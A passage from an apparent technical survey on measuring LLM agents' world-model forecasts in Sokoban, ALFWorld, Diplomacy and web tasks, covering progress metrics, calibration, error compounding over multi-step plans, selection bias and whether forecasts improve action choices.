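Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the weight λ, so failing predictably becomes a strong training signal however small the prediction reward is. When Wang cut the weight from 0.1 to 0.01, the model still collapsed. Removing only the division brought success back to about the level of training without prediction rewards.

Points for partial progress might help here, because failed attempts would also score higher the closer they got to the goal. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, since they used the simulation score only for measurement. However, when their model revises its replies in training, its prompt covers both correctness and progress.

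None of these reasons requires a paper to publish only the total. The judge in *Dyna-Mind* returns the correctness and progress points separately before adding them, so Yu and colleagues could publish both without a new experiment.

### Three separate measurements

It is better to report correctness, true progress and forecast progress separately. Correctness comes from comparing the imagined state with the true one, using the measures for positions, failed actions or screens. If a judge model is necessary, it shouldn't be given the goal or the plan's outcome, because it may grade a forecast more leniently if the plan succeeded.

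True progress needs no language model if a solver is available. Let D(s) be the number of moves in the shortest solution from state s. For a plan of d moves,

true progress = D(s(t)) − D(s(t+d)).

The plan "down, left, down, right" reduces the distance from 4 to 0, so its progress is 4. The plan "down, right" has a progress of 1 and "left, right" has 0. Dividing progress by the number of moves gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which makes plans of different lengths easier to compare. If a plan makes the level unsolvable, the remaining distance is infinite, so these plans can't go into the average and need a separate count.

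The solver is easy to write for a small Sokoban level. A 6-by-6 grid has at most 16 cells inside its outer walls, so one player and one box can be arranged in at most 16 × 15 = 240 ways. A program can search them all almost instantly.

The solver's distance is also a better measure of progress than the box's distance from the target, which the judge in *Dyna-Mind* uses. After the first "down" in the example, the player has to walk left and down to get beside the box. These two moves don't bring the box any closer to the target, so a judge following the rules strictly would give them no credit for progress. The solver counts them as 2, because they reduce the remaining moves from three to one.

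For ALFWorld, Chen and Chen compute the shortest remaining plan with Fast Downward, a general planning program. In their data, an impossible action always adds one step to the total, since it leaves the state unchanged, while a possible but suboptimal action adds 1.51 steps on average. The planner knows where every object is, so an agent that doesn't know this makes true progress partly by luck. In 572 of the 1,590 situations, the best action was to visit or open something the agent hadn't yet come across, and results for these should go in a separate row.

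Forecast progress is how much closer to the goal the agent says its plan will bring it. If the agent describes a complete state, one can run the solver on that description:

forecast progress = D(s(t)) − D(ŝ(t+d)).

Forecast progress minus true progress measures how optimistic the agent was. In the table at the start of this section, the agent that planned "down, right" expected the box to reach the target. Its forecast progress was 4 and its true progress was 1, so it was too optimistic by 3 moves. A forecast can also be false without being optimistic, as when the agent misplaces the player in a level it has just solved. The solver can't give a distance for impossible imagined states, such as a player standing inside a wall.

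It also helps to report how often each of the four cases occurs, because averages can hide the relation between forecasts and plans. Suppose two agents each forecast correctly on 60 of 100 turns and make progress on 60. For one agent, these could be the same 60 turns. The other might do both on 36 turns, only one on 48 and neither on 16, as expected if accuracy and progress were unrelated.

### An agent that says "80%"

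Many agents express their forecast progress as a probability of success. In the Sokoban reply from *Dyna-Mind*, the agent gives "around 80%" for the branch "down, left, down" and "around 100%" for the full solution. An agent can imagine a state correctly and still get this probability wrong, because predicting a state and judging how promising it is are different skills. GPT-4, for example, was much better at recognizing a won text game from its true final state than at predicting the next state.

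The extraction step already collects these percentages, but Yu and colleagues don't compare them with what happened. Such a comparison would require care because the numbers are "discounted success rates", not plain probabilities. In the system that produced the training examples, a value model estimates the chance of success and reduces it by 5% for each step still needed. An agent that is certain to succeed in four more steps should therefore say 81%, since 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. The branch the agent rated at 80% ends one move short of the solution, so a perfect forecaster would have said 95%.

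A simpler approach is to ask the agent for the probability of a clearly defined event. One possible event is that the plan, executed exactly as written, solves the level. Replaying the plan shows immediately whether it does. Another is that the agent eventually solves the level if it continues from the end of the plan. Testing this requires letting the agent play on from there, preferably several times, because its later choices may vary.

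The *Brier score* measures how well such probabilities match the outcomes. If the agent states probability pᵢ for plan i, and yᵢ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, then

Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better. An agent that says 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. If it says 80% for 100 plans and a share q of them succeed, its average can be split into two parts:

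Brier score = (0.8 − q)² + q(1 − q).

| Plans that succeed | Calibration error, (0.8 − q)² | Spread of outcomes, q(1 − q) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 80 of 100 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 20 of 100 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

An agent is *calibrated* if the plans it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time. The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but the one in the first row has a better Brier score because it always succeeds. A paper that reported only the Brier score would therefore mix forecasting with success again, so it should also report the calibration error. When an agent uses several percentages, one can calculate the calibration error for each and average them, weighted by how often the agent used each percentage.

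Calibration alone doesn't make an agent's forecasts useful for choosing between plans. An agent that succeeds half the time and says "50%" before every plan is calibrated, but it gives every plan the same chance of success. Its Brier score of 0.25 is the baseline that an agent with the same success rate has to beat.

Turns from the same episode often share an outcome. If an agent gives an 80% chance of success on ten turns of an episode and then fails, that is closer to one failed forecast than to ten. The margin of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole episodes, as Chen and Chen do with whole games.

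## Plans of several steps

In the Sokoban level from *Dyna-Mind*, the solution "down, left, down, right" takes the agent through four new states. Suppose an agent wrongly thinks that a wall blocks the second move but makes no other mistake. The number of wrong forecasts then depends on whether it sees the true state after each move.

| Move | True state | Forecast if corrected after every move | Forecast if never corrected |
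|---|---|---|---|
| down | Player (3, 2), box (4, 2) | Correct | Correct |
| left | Player (3, 1), box (4, 2) | Player still at (3, 2) | Player still at (3, 2) |
| down | Player (4, 1), box (4, 2) | Correct | Player still at (3, 2) |
| right | Player (4, 2), box (4, 3) | Correct | Player still at (3, 2), box still at (4, 2) |

In the corrected test, the experimenter gives the agent the true state after every move and asks only for the next state, and the agent gets three of four right. In the uncorrected test, the agent continues from the state it imagined and gets one right, although it applies the rules properly to the last two moves. From (3, 2), the box can't go further down and there is a wall to the right.

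The corrected test measures how well an agent predicts each transition in a plan. The uncorrected test is closer to ordinary planning, because an agent usually writes a whole branch before seeing the result of the first move. Running both tests on the same plans shows how much earlier mistakes reduce the accuracy of later predictions.

The term "open loop" is ambiguous and best avoided here. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses it for forecasts without correction, while *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for forecasts that start from the true state each time.

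Ni and colleagues ran both tests on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. Each model forecast five successive boards in 500 games. In one version, the model received every player's orders, and in the other it received only one player's. The table gives each model's F1 score for the fifth board as a percentage.

| Model | All orders, corrected | All orders, uncorrected | One player's orders, corrected | One player's orders, uncorrected |
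|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Diplomacy | 97.9 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on Diplomacy | 97.5 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 96.4 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 53.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 91.7 | 65.7 | 85.9 | 52.8 |

Given corrections and every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol, running at low reasoning effort, scored within two points of the small trained models. Without corrections, it fell 8 to 11 points behind them. When the models had to guess the other players' orders, all four lost more than 30 points without corrections. Their corrected scores of about 86% were not much higher than the 81.5% that copying the current board scored in the one-step test.

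One-step and multi-step tests can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied small networks that predict a robot's motion. Networks trained on true states made slightly better one-step forecasts than networks trained on their own forecasts, but at 368 steps the error of those trained on true states was 5.9 times as large.

### Accuracy by depth and the first error

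A long forecast needs at least two curves:

A(k) = share of plans whose imagined state after move k is correct

S(k) = share of plans whose imagined states are all correct up to move k

A(k) can rise again if a later mistake undoes an earlier one, but S(k) never rises. The *step of the first error* is the first move after which the imagined state is wrong, which is 2 in the example above. Only plans with at least k moves count at depth k, and long plans tend to come from hard levels, so a curve may fall partly because the levels are harder. One can check this by redrawing the curve for only the longest plans.

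Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, measured when a model made its first error in three small simulations with known rules. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, received the rules and forecast 20 steps, each from its own previous forecast. On average, its first error came at step 1.4 in a simulation of a software team, 2.0 in one of a hospital queue and 11.2 in one of a shared orchard. A single average over all three would have hidden these differences. None of the model's 24 runs was correct for all 20 steps.

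Schwoebel and colleagues record runs without any error as step 21, so the average depends on where the test stops. It is clearer to report the number of error-free runs separately, or to give S(k).

A long run without errors doesn't prove that a forecaster has learned the rules, either. Schwoebel and colleagues also tested a simple program that looks up the most similar transition it has stored. With 10,000 stored transitions, it completed all eight runs without an error, but it correctly predicted only 30% of the transitions in a set chosen to cover every rule.

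### The simple model of error growth

If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, provided all earlier steps were right, then

S(d) = p^d.

With a per-step accuracy of p = 0.95, a ten-step forecast is correct at every step with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The first error comes at step 1/(1 − p) = 20 on average, but more than half of forecasts contain an error by step 14. Raising p only slightly, to 0.99, increases the ten-step probability to about 0.90.

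The exact version, which *ROTE* (2026) gives for sequence prediction, lets the error rate differ from step to step. If εⱼ is the chance of an error at step j when everything before it was right, then

S(d) = (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_d).

This always holds, but the simple model holds only if every εⱼ equals 1 − p. Its answer can be far off if p is just the average share of correct steps. Suppose an agent gets 95% of the steps right in 100 ten-step plans, which makes 50 errors. If each error falls in a different plan, 50 plans are entirely correct. If the errors are all the steps of five plans, the other 95 are entirely correct. The simple model gives about 60, which is one possibility between these extremes.

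Errors cluster for several reasons. One is that an agent that misunderstands a rule will repeat the error whenever the rule comes up, and may be perfect on levels where it doesn't. If p is 1 on half the levels and 0.9 on the other half, the average is still 0.95, but 67% of ten-step forecasts are right at every step.

Errors can also block later actions, as in the opening example, where one imagined wall made three forecasts wrong. Counting these as three independent mistakes would make the agent look much worse at predicting single moves than it is.

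Finally, errors can *cancel*, as in the earlier example where the agent predicted that the box would reach the target one turn too early. A wall can also cancel an error. If the agent thinks the player is one cell too far left, and the plan is to walk right until a wall stops it, the imagined and true players end up in the same cell. In such cases p^d underestimates A(d), even if it estimates S(d) correctly.

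For states made of numbers, *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) gives an upper limit on the error after K steps:

error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1)).

Here ε is the largest one-step error, and L is the largest factor by which the true dynamics can multiply the distance between two states in one step. After ten steps, the error is at most about 2ε for L = 0.5, 10ε for L = 1 and 113ε for L = 1.5. In Sokoban, walking into a wall can close the distance between two states, but a step can also widen it, because a one-cell error in the player's position can determine whether a box moves.

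In *PAN 2*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) combined a language model that describes what will happen with a second network that turns the description into video. They tested the system on 100 plans for household chores, averaging 4.6 steps, and scored each step separately. It carried out 75.1% of steps but only 34.0% of full plans. If steps failed independently, about 27% of plans would succeed (0.751 to the power 4.6), so the failures were somewhat concentrated in certain plans. Chen and colleagues also calculate that with 90% of steps correct, at least 48% of these plans would succeed however the failures were distributed.

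In Diplomacy, uncorrected forecasts can do worse than the simple model predicts. When given all orders and corrections, GPT-6-Sol got the entire fifth board right 57.2% of the time. At that rate, it would get five steps in a row right 6% of the time, but without corrections it got the fifth board right only 0.2% of the time. The comparison is rough because phases of the game differ in difficulty, and because an unparseable reply ended the run and counted as wrong from then on. Still, it suggests that GPT-6-Sol forecasts less accurately from a board it has got wrong.

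A model can predict the effects of a whole plan at once to try to avoid passing errors from one state to the next. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), the model writes all the changes in one structured answer, without a separate call for each state. Each part of the answer still depends on the text before it, so an early mistake can spread.

Another option is to ask the model only for the final state. This removes the chain of forecasts but makes the single forecast harder, and the evidence is mixed. Ni and colleagues asked models whether prices on Polymarket, a betting market, would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours. A trained Qwen3-8B was right 63.8% of the time when it answered directly and 61.2% when it forecast hour by hour. GPT-6-Luna was right 35.6% of the time when it answered directly and 57.4% when it forecast hour by hour. The hourly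 forecasts also had an advantage, because the models were given real trading activity as it came in.

### Whole episodes inside a world model

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as separate world models, first on single steps and then over whole episodes. Besides ALFWorld, they used SciWorld (science experiments in text), TextWorld (text adventures), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and StableToolBench (calls to software tools).

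In the one-step test, the model reads the true history and the next action, then predicts the text of the next observation and whether the task is complete. A prediction counts as correct only if both parts match the real result exactly. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without examples in the prompt and then with three.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
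| GPT-4o-mini | 45.2 → 63.8 | 40.7 → 56.3 | 0.4 → 11.4 | 56.6 → 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 → 56.9 | 45.8 → 49.0 | 7.9 → 14.1 | 58.2 → 64.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 42.6 → 62.6 | 34.1 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 11.7 | 52.5 → 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.6 → 63.4 | 35.7 → 51.6 | 0.0 → 13.4 | 58.1 → 64.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 → 67.1 | 13.1 → 49.4 | 9.2 → 44.3 | 46.1 → 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0 → 61.9 | 44.8 → 61.2 | 3.5 → 40.4 | 57.6 → 66.1 |
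| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.7 → 77.0 | 56.8 → 73.1 | 17.7 → 49.1 | 58.8 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on transitions | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on transitions | 99.7 | 98.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 |

Three examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SciWorld from 56.83% to 73.08%. Li and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models already know much about these environments and adapt quickly. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the environment's wording, which an exact match requires. Without examples, GPT-5 scored far below GPT-4o-mini on SciWorld, but it is unlikely to have understood the environment so much less well. On StableToolBench, no prompted model matched a single output exactly, while the trained models matched about 49%.

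The trained models had learned from at least 40,000 of GPT-4o's episodes in each of the four environments in the table. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, they also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. Their scores of 99% and 98% therefore show that they had learned the rules, but don't measure whether they could guess hidden details, such as what was in a closed drawer.

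For whole episodes, Li and colleagues let an agent act inside the trained world model, which supplies every observation. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment and computed a *consistency ratio*:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent acts in the real environment.

These are the results for the Qwen world model, averaged over seven agents:

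| Environment | Success in the real environment (%) | Success inside the world model (%) | Success when replayed (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 | 0.67 |

The ratio compares success rates and doesn't measure whether the imagined states were correct. Under the simple model, a one-step accuracy of 98.6% would produce at least one error in a quarter of 20-step episodes, but many of these errors don't affect the task. The ratio can also exceed 1, as it did for GPT-4.1 in ALFWorld (1.04).

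The ratio can also hide how much the world model overestimates success. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 50.0% of SciWorld episodes inside the world model, but only 36.6% of its action sequences worked when replayed in the real environment. It succeeded 36.8% of the time when acting directly in the real environment, so its ratio of replay success to direct success was a nearly perfect 0.99. Researchers should report the gap between success inside the world model and success on replay alongside the ratio.

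WebShop's low ratio came mainly from search results. A world model can learn to predict what happens when a shopper clicks on a product, but not which products the shop will list for a new search. When Li and colleagues started the episodes from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, because most of what followed that one real observation was predictable. This suggests that correcting only the steps that reveal new content is a useful compromise between correcting every step and correcting none.

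The ratio also depends on which agent is acting. The world model was trained on GPT-4o's behavior and did worse with agents that behaved differently. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, adding other agents' episodes to the training data raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75. Accuracy measured on one agent's plans may therefore not hold for another's.

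### Next pages and full procedures

Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, compared short and long forecasts on websites and desktop software. They gave three models three tests:

- *Next state*: the model sees a page and an action, and chooses the true next page from two similar ones (100 cases).
- *Full procedure*: the model sees the goal and the first screen, and writes a complete plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges whether the plan agrees with a tutorial (40 cases).
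- *Milestones*: the model sees parts of two attempts and chooses the one that is more likely to succeed (98 cases).

| Model | Next state (%) | Full procedure (%) | Full procedure with tutorials (%) | Milestones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77 | 50 | 90 | 83.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81 | 55 | 85 | 85.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86 | 65 | 95 | 86.7 |

Mei and colleagues conclude that models predict the next state well but get worse over long procedures. The comparison between the two tasks is weaker than it looks, because guessing scores 50% on a choice between two pages and close to 0% on a written plan. If a model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, the next-state scores correspond to knowing 54%, 62% and 72% of the answers, only a little above the scores for full procedures.

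The tutorials' large effect suggests a lack of knowledge about particular menus and buttons more than an inability to keep track of many steps. Part of the effect also comes from the evaluation method, since the judge checks plans against tutorials.

Their other experiment tests depth more directly by letting agents imagine between one and four steps ahead before acting. WebDreamer, an earlier method without tutorials, stopped improving at about two steps and then got worse. R-WoM, which reads tutorials while imagining, peaked at about three. The tutorials may not explain the whole difference, because R-WoM also writes all the steps in one pass, while WebDreamer makes a separate model call for each.

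### Picking the future that looks best

An agent that imagines the outcomes of several plans and picks the plan with the best forecast tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose each of four plans would bring the agent two moves closer to the goal, but the agent forecasts gains of 1, 2, 1 and 4 moves. The forecasts are right on average, but the agent picks the last plan and expects twice the progress it will get.

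The size of this *selection bias* is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let all options have the same true value v, and let the forecast for option i be v + σZᵢ, where the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The agent picks the option with the largest Zᵢ. With four options, the expected overestimate is

σ × ∫ z · 4Φ(z)³φ(z) dz ≈ 1.03σ,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw falls below z. The overestimate is 0.56σ for two options, 1.54σ for ten and 2.07σ for 32. If the forecasts share some of their error, for example because the agent has misread the same box in all of them, the bias is smaller. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, it shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

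If an agent's options are equally good, errors in its predictions do no harm beyond making the result worse than predicted. When the options differ, the same errors can make the agent choose a worse one. Replaying the rejected branches as well as the chosen one helps distinguish selection bias from general optimism, which affects the predictions for chosen and rejected branches alike.

Ni and colleagues found this pattern in Diplomacy. A program trained on human games proposed up to 32 sets of orders, a trained Qwen3-1.7B predicted the board after each, and the agent played the set with the best predicted result. When Qwen was given only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain of the chosen set grew with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not. When Qwen was also given the other players' orders, the real gain grew too. With ten candidates, the agent did nearly as well as one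 that compared them using the game's real rules.

They also had the agent play ten-phase stretches inside each model, then replayed its orders in the real game. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centers (the territories players compete for) as it had at the start. An agent playing directly in the real game succeeded 65.0% of the time.

| Model | Orders it was given | Success inside the model (%) | Success when replayed (%) |
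|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | All players' | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Agent's only | 82.8 | 42.2 |
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's only | 83.6 | 39.8 |

The models overestimated by about 40 points in the last two rows because they simulated opponents who were too easy to beat. This isn't selection bias, since the agent did not use the forecasts to choose between candidates. A planner that also picked the best of several such forecasts would add selection bias to this error.

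An agent can also select by asking the world model repeatedly. In WebShop, Li and colleagues let agents simulate a purchase before checking out, and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. This helped all seven agents, but allowing more checks didn't always help more. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% when it could check up to twice, but only to 25.6% when it could check up to 50 times. Li and colleagues think repeated checking changes how the agent behaves. Selection may also contribute to the smaller gain, because each extra check is another chance for the world model to predict success wrongly.

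### Planning with a program

A planner can also use a program to predict states. Schwoebel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write a program from the rules of each simulation, and accepted it if it ran properly and kept certain quantities within stated limits. These programs matched the true states in all 24 of their 20-step runs.

They then tested planning in the software-team simulation, where the score after 12 steps is the work shipped, minus the bugs, minus half the "debt" from rushed work. At each step, the planner tried every short sequence of actions in its model and carried out the best action in the real simulation.

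| Method | Steps ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by the language model | 3 | 7.5 |
| The true rules | 3 | 7.5 |
| Simple rule of thumb, no model | none | 5.0 |
| Random actions | none | 3.8 |
| Language-model forecasts | 2 | 0.0 |

Planning with the language model's forecasts thus worked worse than acting at random. Trying every sequence may have contributed, because the more sequences are tried, the more likely it is that a false forecast will make one of them look good.

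But the comparison isn't equal, because the program looked three steps ahead and the language model only two. The language model already took 86 seconds per episode with two steps, while the program took 0.03 seconds. Running the program with two steps would show how much of the gap comes from depth.

The planner also treated every reply it couldn't parse as a forecast that nothing would change, so it may have rejected good actions because the replies were badly formatted. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge this and have since added a count of such replies to their code, but the published score doesn't separate them from false forecasts. They argue that planning with an unverified model was harmful either way, which is fair for this planner. But the score of 0.0 doesn't cleanly measure how much inaccurate forecasts harm decisions, and it comes from one small model in one simulation.

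When Schwoebel and colleagues asked the same 7-billion-parameter model to write programs for simulations with more interacting rules, the programs' accuracy on test transitions fell from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with 16. A wrong program makes the same mistake every time the faulty rule applies, so p^d poorly predicts how its errors grow.

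## Whether accurate imagined states lead to better choices

Researchers usually test whether imagined outcomes help an agent by removing them and checking whether it does worse. Chen and Chen argue that this is a poor test because it also removes the text about each option. An agent that imagines outcomes rates "go to fridge 1" next to a sentence or two about that action, while an agent that doesn't rates the command alone. If the first agent chooses better, the outcomes it imagined may have helped, but so may the extra text, regardless of its content.

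Removing forecasts to measure their value can produce a false result. In one version of the experiment, Gemma-4-31B saw four actions side by side and named the best one. It was right 63.6% of the time without forecasts and 69.2% of the time with its own, which would suggest that forecasts add 5.6 percentage points. But when a neutral filler sentence of the same length replaced each forecast, Gemma was right 70.3% of the time.

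Comparing a whole planner with an agent that acts directly is even less informative. WebDreamer, which forecasts the outcome of each candidate action and picks the most promising one, raised a GPT-4o agent's success on web tasks from 26.0% to 37.0%. But WebDreamer also proposes several actions and chooses among them, which the direct agent doesn't do. In Chen and Chen's household tasks, adding only that step raised Qwen3.8-27B's success by 6.7 points and lowered Gemma's by the same amount.

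### Changing only the note

Chen and Chen therefore kept the planner fixed and changed only the note it is given about each action. The model receives the task, the recent history, one action and its note, and rates the action from 1 to 9. For each action, the planner averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, and then picks the action with the highest average.

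The 1,590 decisions come from 267 ALFWorld games. An optimal planning program played each game, with about a quarter of its actions after the first replaced by random ones to include detours and mistakes. Each decision offers the action the program would take, two other possible actions, and one that worked elsewhere in the game but can't be executed now. Choosing at random would be right about 26% of the time.

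The planning program also grades the choices. With D(s) again the length of the shortest plan from state s, the cost of an action a that leads to state s′ is

Q(s, a) = 1 + D(s′),

and the *regret* of a choice is its cost minus the cost of the best candidate. The Sokoban level from *Dyna-Mind* gives a simple example. The solution takes four moves and starts with "down", so "down" costs 4. Moving right into the wall costs 5, because the player has used up a move and still needs four. Moving left costs 6, because the player has to come back first. The regrets are 0, 1 and 2. Accuracy would treat the last two choices as equally wrong.

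The first row of the table gives the percentage of correct choices without notes, and the other rows give the change in points.

| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text, as long as the forecast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The action's purpose, with no forecast | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own forecast | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
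| Its forecast for a different candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True result, with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
| True result of a different candidate | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| Its own forecast, with executability corrected | +5.2 | +2.1 | +2.3 |
| True result, without the lists of objects | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| True result | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The models' own forecasts made no measurable difference to how well they chose. The models did use the notes, since misleading notes made their choices much worse and true ones made them better. True results also roughly halved regret for the two larger models, from 0.17 steps to 0.08 and 0.09, while their own forecasts changed it by at most 0.01.

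Correcting what the forecasts said about whether an action could be executed was enough to make them useful. Llama's forecasts described most impossible actions as successful, so they gave it no information about which actions to avoid. The larger models, Qwen and Gemma, made this mistake much less often, but their forecasts were less reliable in the decisions where the models needed them more. In about 60% of decisions, these models already gave the impossible action their lowest rating without any notes. Their forecasts predicted the failure in 80% to 84% of these cases, but in only 62% of the others.

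If this explanation is right, forecasts from a more knowledgeable model should help. Llama's accuracy was 5.0 points higher with Qwen's forecasts than with no notes, while Qwen's accuracy fell by 3.3 points when it was given Llama's. Gemma, which was already about as good as Qwen at recognizing impossible actions, gained nothing from Qwen's forecasts.

But more accurate forecasts don't always improve choices. When the models had to check an action's preconditions before forecasting, they recognized many more impossible actions, but only Qwen's choices improved, by 1.3 points.

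### How much a perfect forecaster could gain

The gain of 8 to 11 points from true results is too high a target for a forecaster, because some of it comes from information no forecaster could have. For example, if the agent is considering whether to open a drawer, the true result shows what is inside.

True results raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points in the 572 decisions where the best action was to explore somewhere new. The overall gains imply increases of about 6 points for Llama, 1 for Qwen and 2 for Gemma in the other 1,018 decisions.

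The row without lists of objects therefore gives a better estimate of the gain from perfect knowledge of the rules, about 2.5 points for the two larger models. This estimate may be slightly too low, because the edited results also leave out objects the agent had already seen and could have remembered.

The figure also depends on the test's design, because every decision included exactly one impossible action. The more often an agent proposes impossible actions, the more it would gain from predicting whether an action can be executed.

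### Whole episodes

Chen and Chen then ran full episodes of up to 40 steps on 134 unseen games. At each step, the agent sampled eight actions, and the planner compared the four distinct actions that were sampled most often.

| Method | Qwen success (%) | Qwen steps | Gemma success (%) | Gemma steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 74.6 | 17.4 | 77.6 | 17.3 |
| Comparing actions, no notes | 81.3 | 17.3 | 70.9 | 19.2 |
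| With each action's purpose | 86.6 | 15.8 | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| With recalled observations | 87.3 | 14.7 | 72.4 | 18.5 |
| With its own forecasts | 90.3 | 13.7 | 76.9 | 18.0 |
| With forecasts for other candidates | 76.1 | 20.8 | not tested | not tested |
| With true results | 88.8 | 12.7 | 77.6 | 17.3 |

Qwen's own forecasts had no effect on single decisions, but they now raised its success by 9.0 points. True results raised it by about as much, even though the objects Qwen's forecasts predicted were present only 32% of the time.

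The recalled observations help explain this. For an action that goes to or opens a receptacle, the agent gets a note of what it last saw there or a note that it hasn't been there yet. These notes contain no predictions, but they alone gained 6.0 of the 9.0 points.

Chen and Chen conclude that when an agent is choosing a move, a forecast mostly restates what the agent already knows. Without notes, the model has to search a long history to find what "go to shelf 7" would involve. A forecast of that visit will often repeat what was on the shelf last time, making it obvious that going back is pointless. Qwen's forecasts cut the share of its moves that were return visits from 39% to 32%.

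In the earlier example of the watch and the safe, Qwen without notes went through shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then went through all twelve shelves again and failed. With its own forecasts, it looked in more likely places and finished in 16 steps.

This explanation fits Qwen's results well, but there are several reasons for caution:

- The samples are small. The 9.0-point gain is 12 games, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 14.2 points. Forecasts beat recalled observations by only four games, and true results by two.
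- Gemma's forecasts mainly undid the harm from comparing actions. It succeeded in 76.9% of games with them, slightly less than when it acted directly. Recalled observations added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.
- Some of what the forecasts restate is knowledge about the world. Qwen's guesses about where to find the target were usually wrong but still beat chance, and information about where people keep things isn't in the history.
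- The episodes cover two open models, one text environment, one sampling seed and forecasts one step ahead. Qwen also ran without its reasoning mode. A model that reasons before acting may already recall what it has seen, in which case notes would help it less.

### Giving agents the true outcome

Yu and colleagues tested a different way of using true results in *Dyna-Mind*. At every step, a program replays the plan in the agent's reply, and the agent revises its reply after seeing the actual results. The table gives success rates without and with this feedback, averaged over three runs.

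| Model | Sokoban (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 → 30.0 | 35.4 → 39.1 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 → 41.4 | 51.3 → 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9 → 71.1 | 54.4 → 67.9 |

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that errors in modeling the world hold agents back, especially in ALFWorld. The results are consistent with that, but the feedback also gives the agent a second attempt at its answer and lets it look inside drawers without using a step. Seeing inside drawers could explain why the GPT models gained 13.5 points in ALFWorld but only 3 to 4 in Sokoban, where nothing is hidden. To separate these effects, one could have the agent revise its reply without feedback, and then with feedback that leaves out newly revealed objects.

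The Sokoban results also show that knowing a plan fails can be of little help. GPT-4.1 was shown exactly what its plan would do at every step and still failed 29% of the levels. The feedback covers only the plan the agent proposed, so the agent still has to find a better one.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) provides similar evidence that forecast quality affects an agent's choices. A fixed agent chose the same action as a teacher more often when it had perfect forecasts, and less often when it had noisy ones.

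### An accurate simulator that agents use badly

In all these experiments, the agent received the true result automatically. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let agents decide when to ask for it. They gave nine models that take images as well as text an exact copy of the environment, where an agent could try an action before taking it for real. The tasks were the four from *VAGEN*: Sokoban, FrozenLake, navigation in a 3D home and manipulation with a robot arm.

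| Model | Success without simulator (%) | Success with simulator (%) | Episodes in which it used the simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 100 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42 | 38 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
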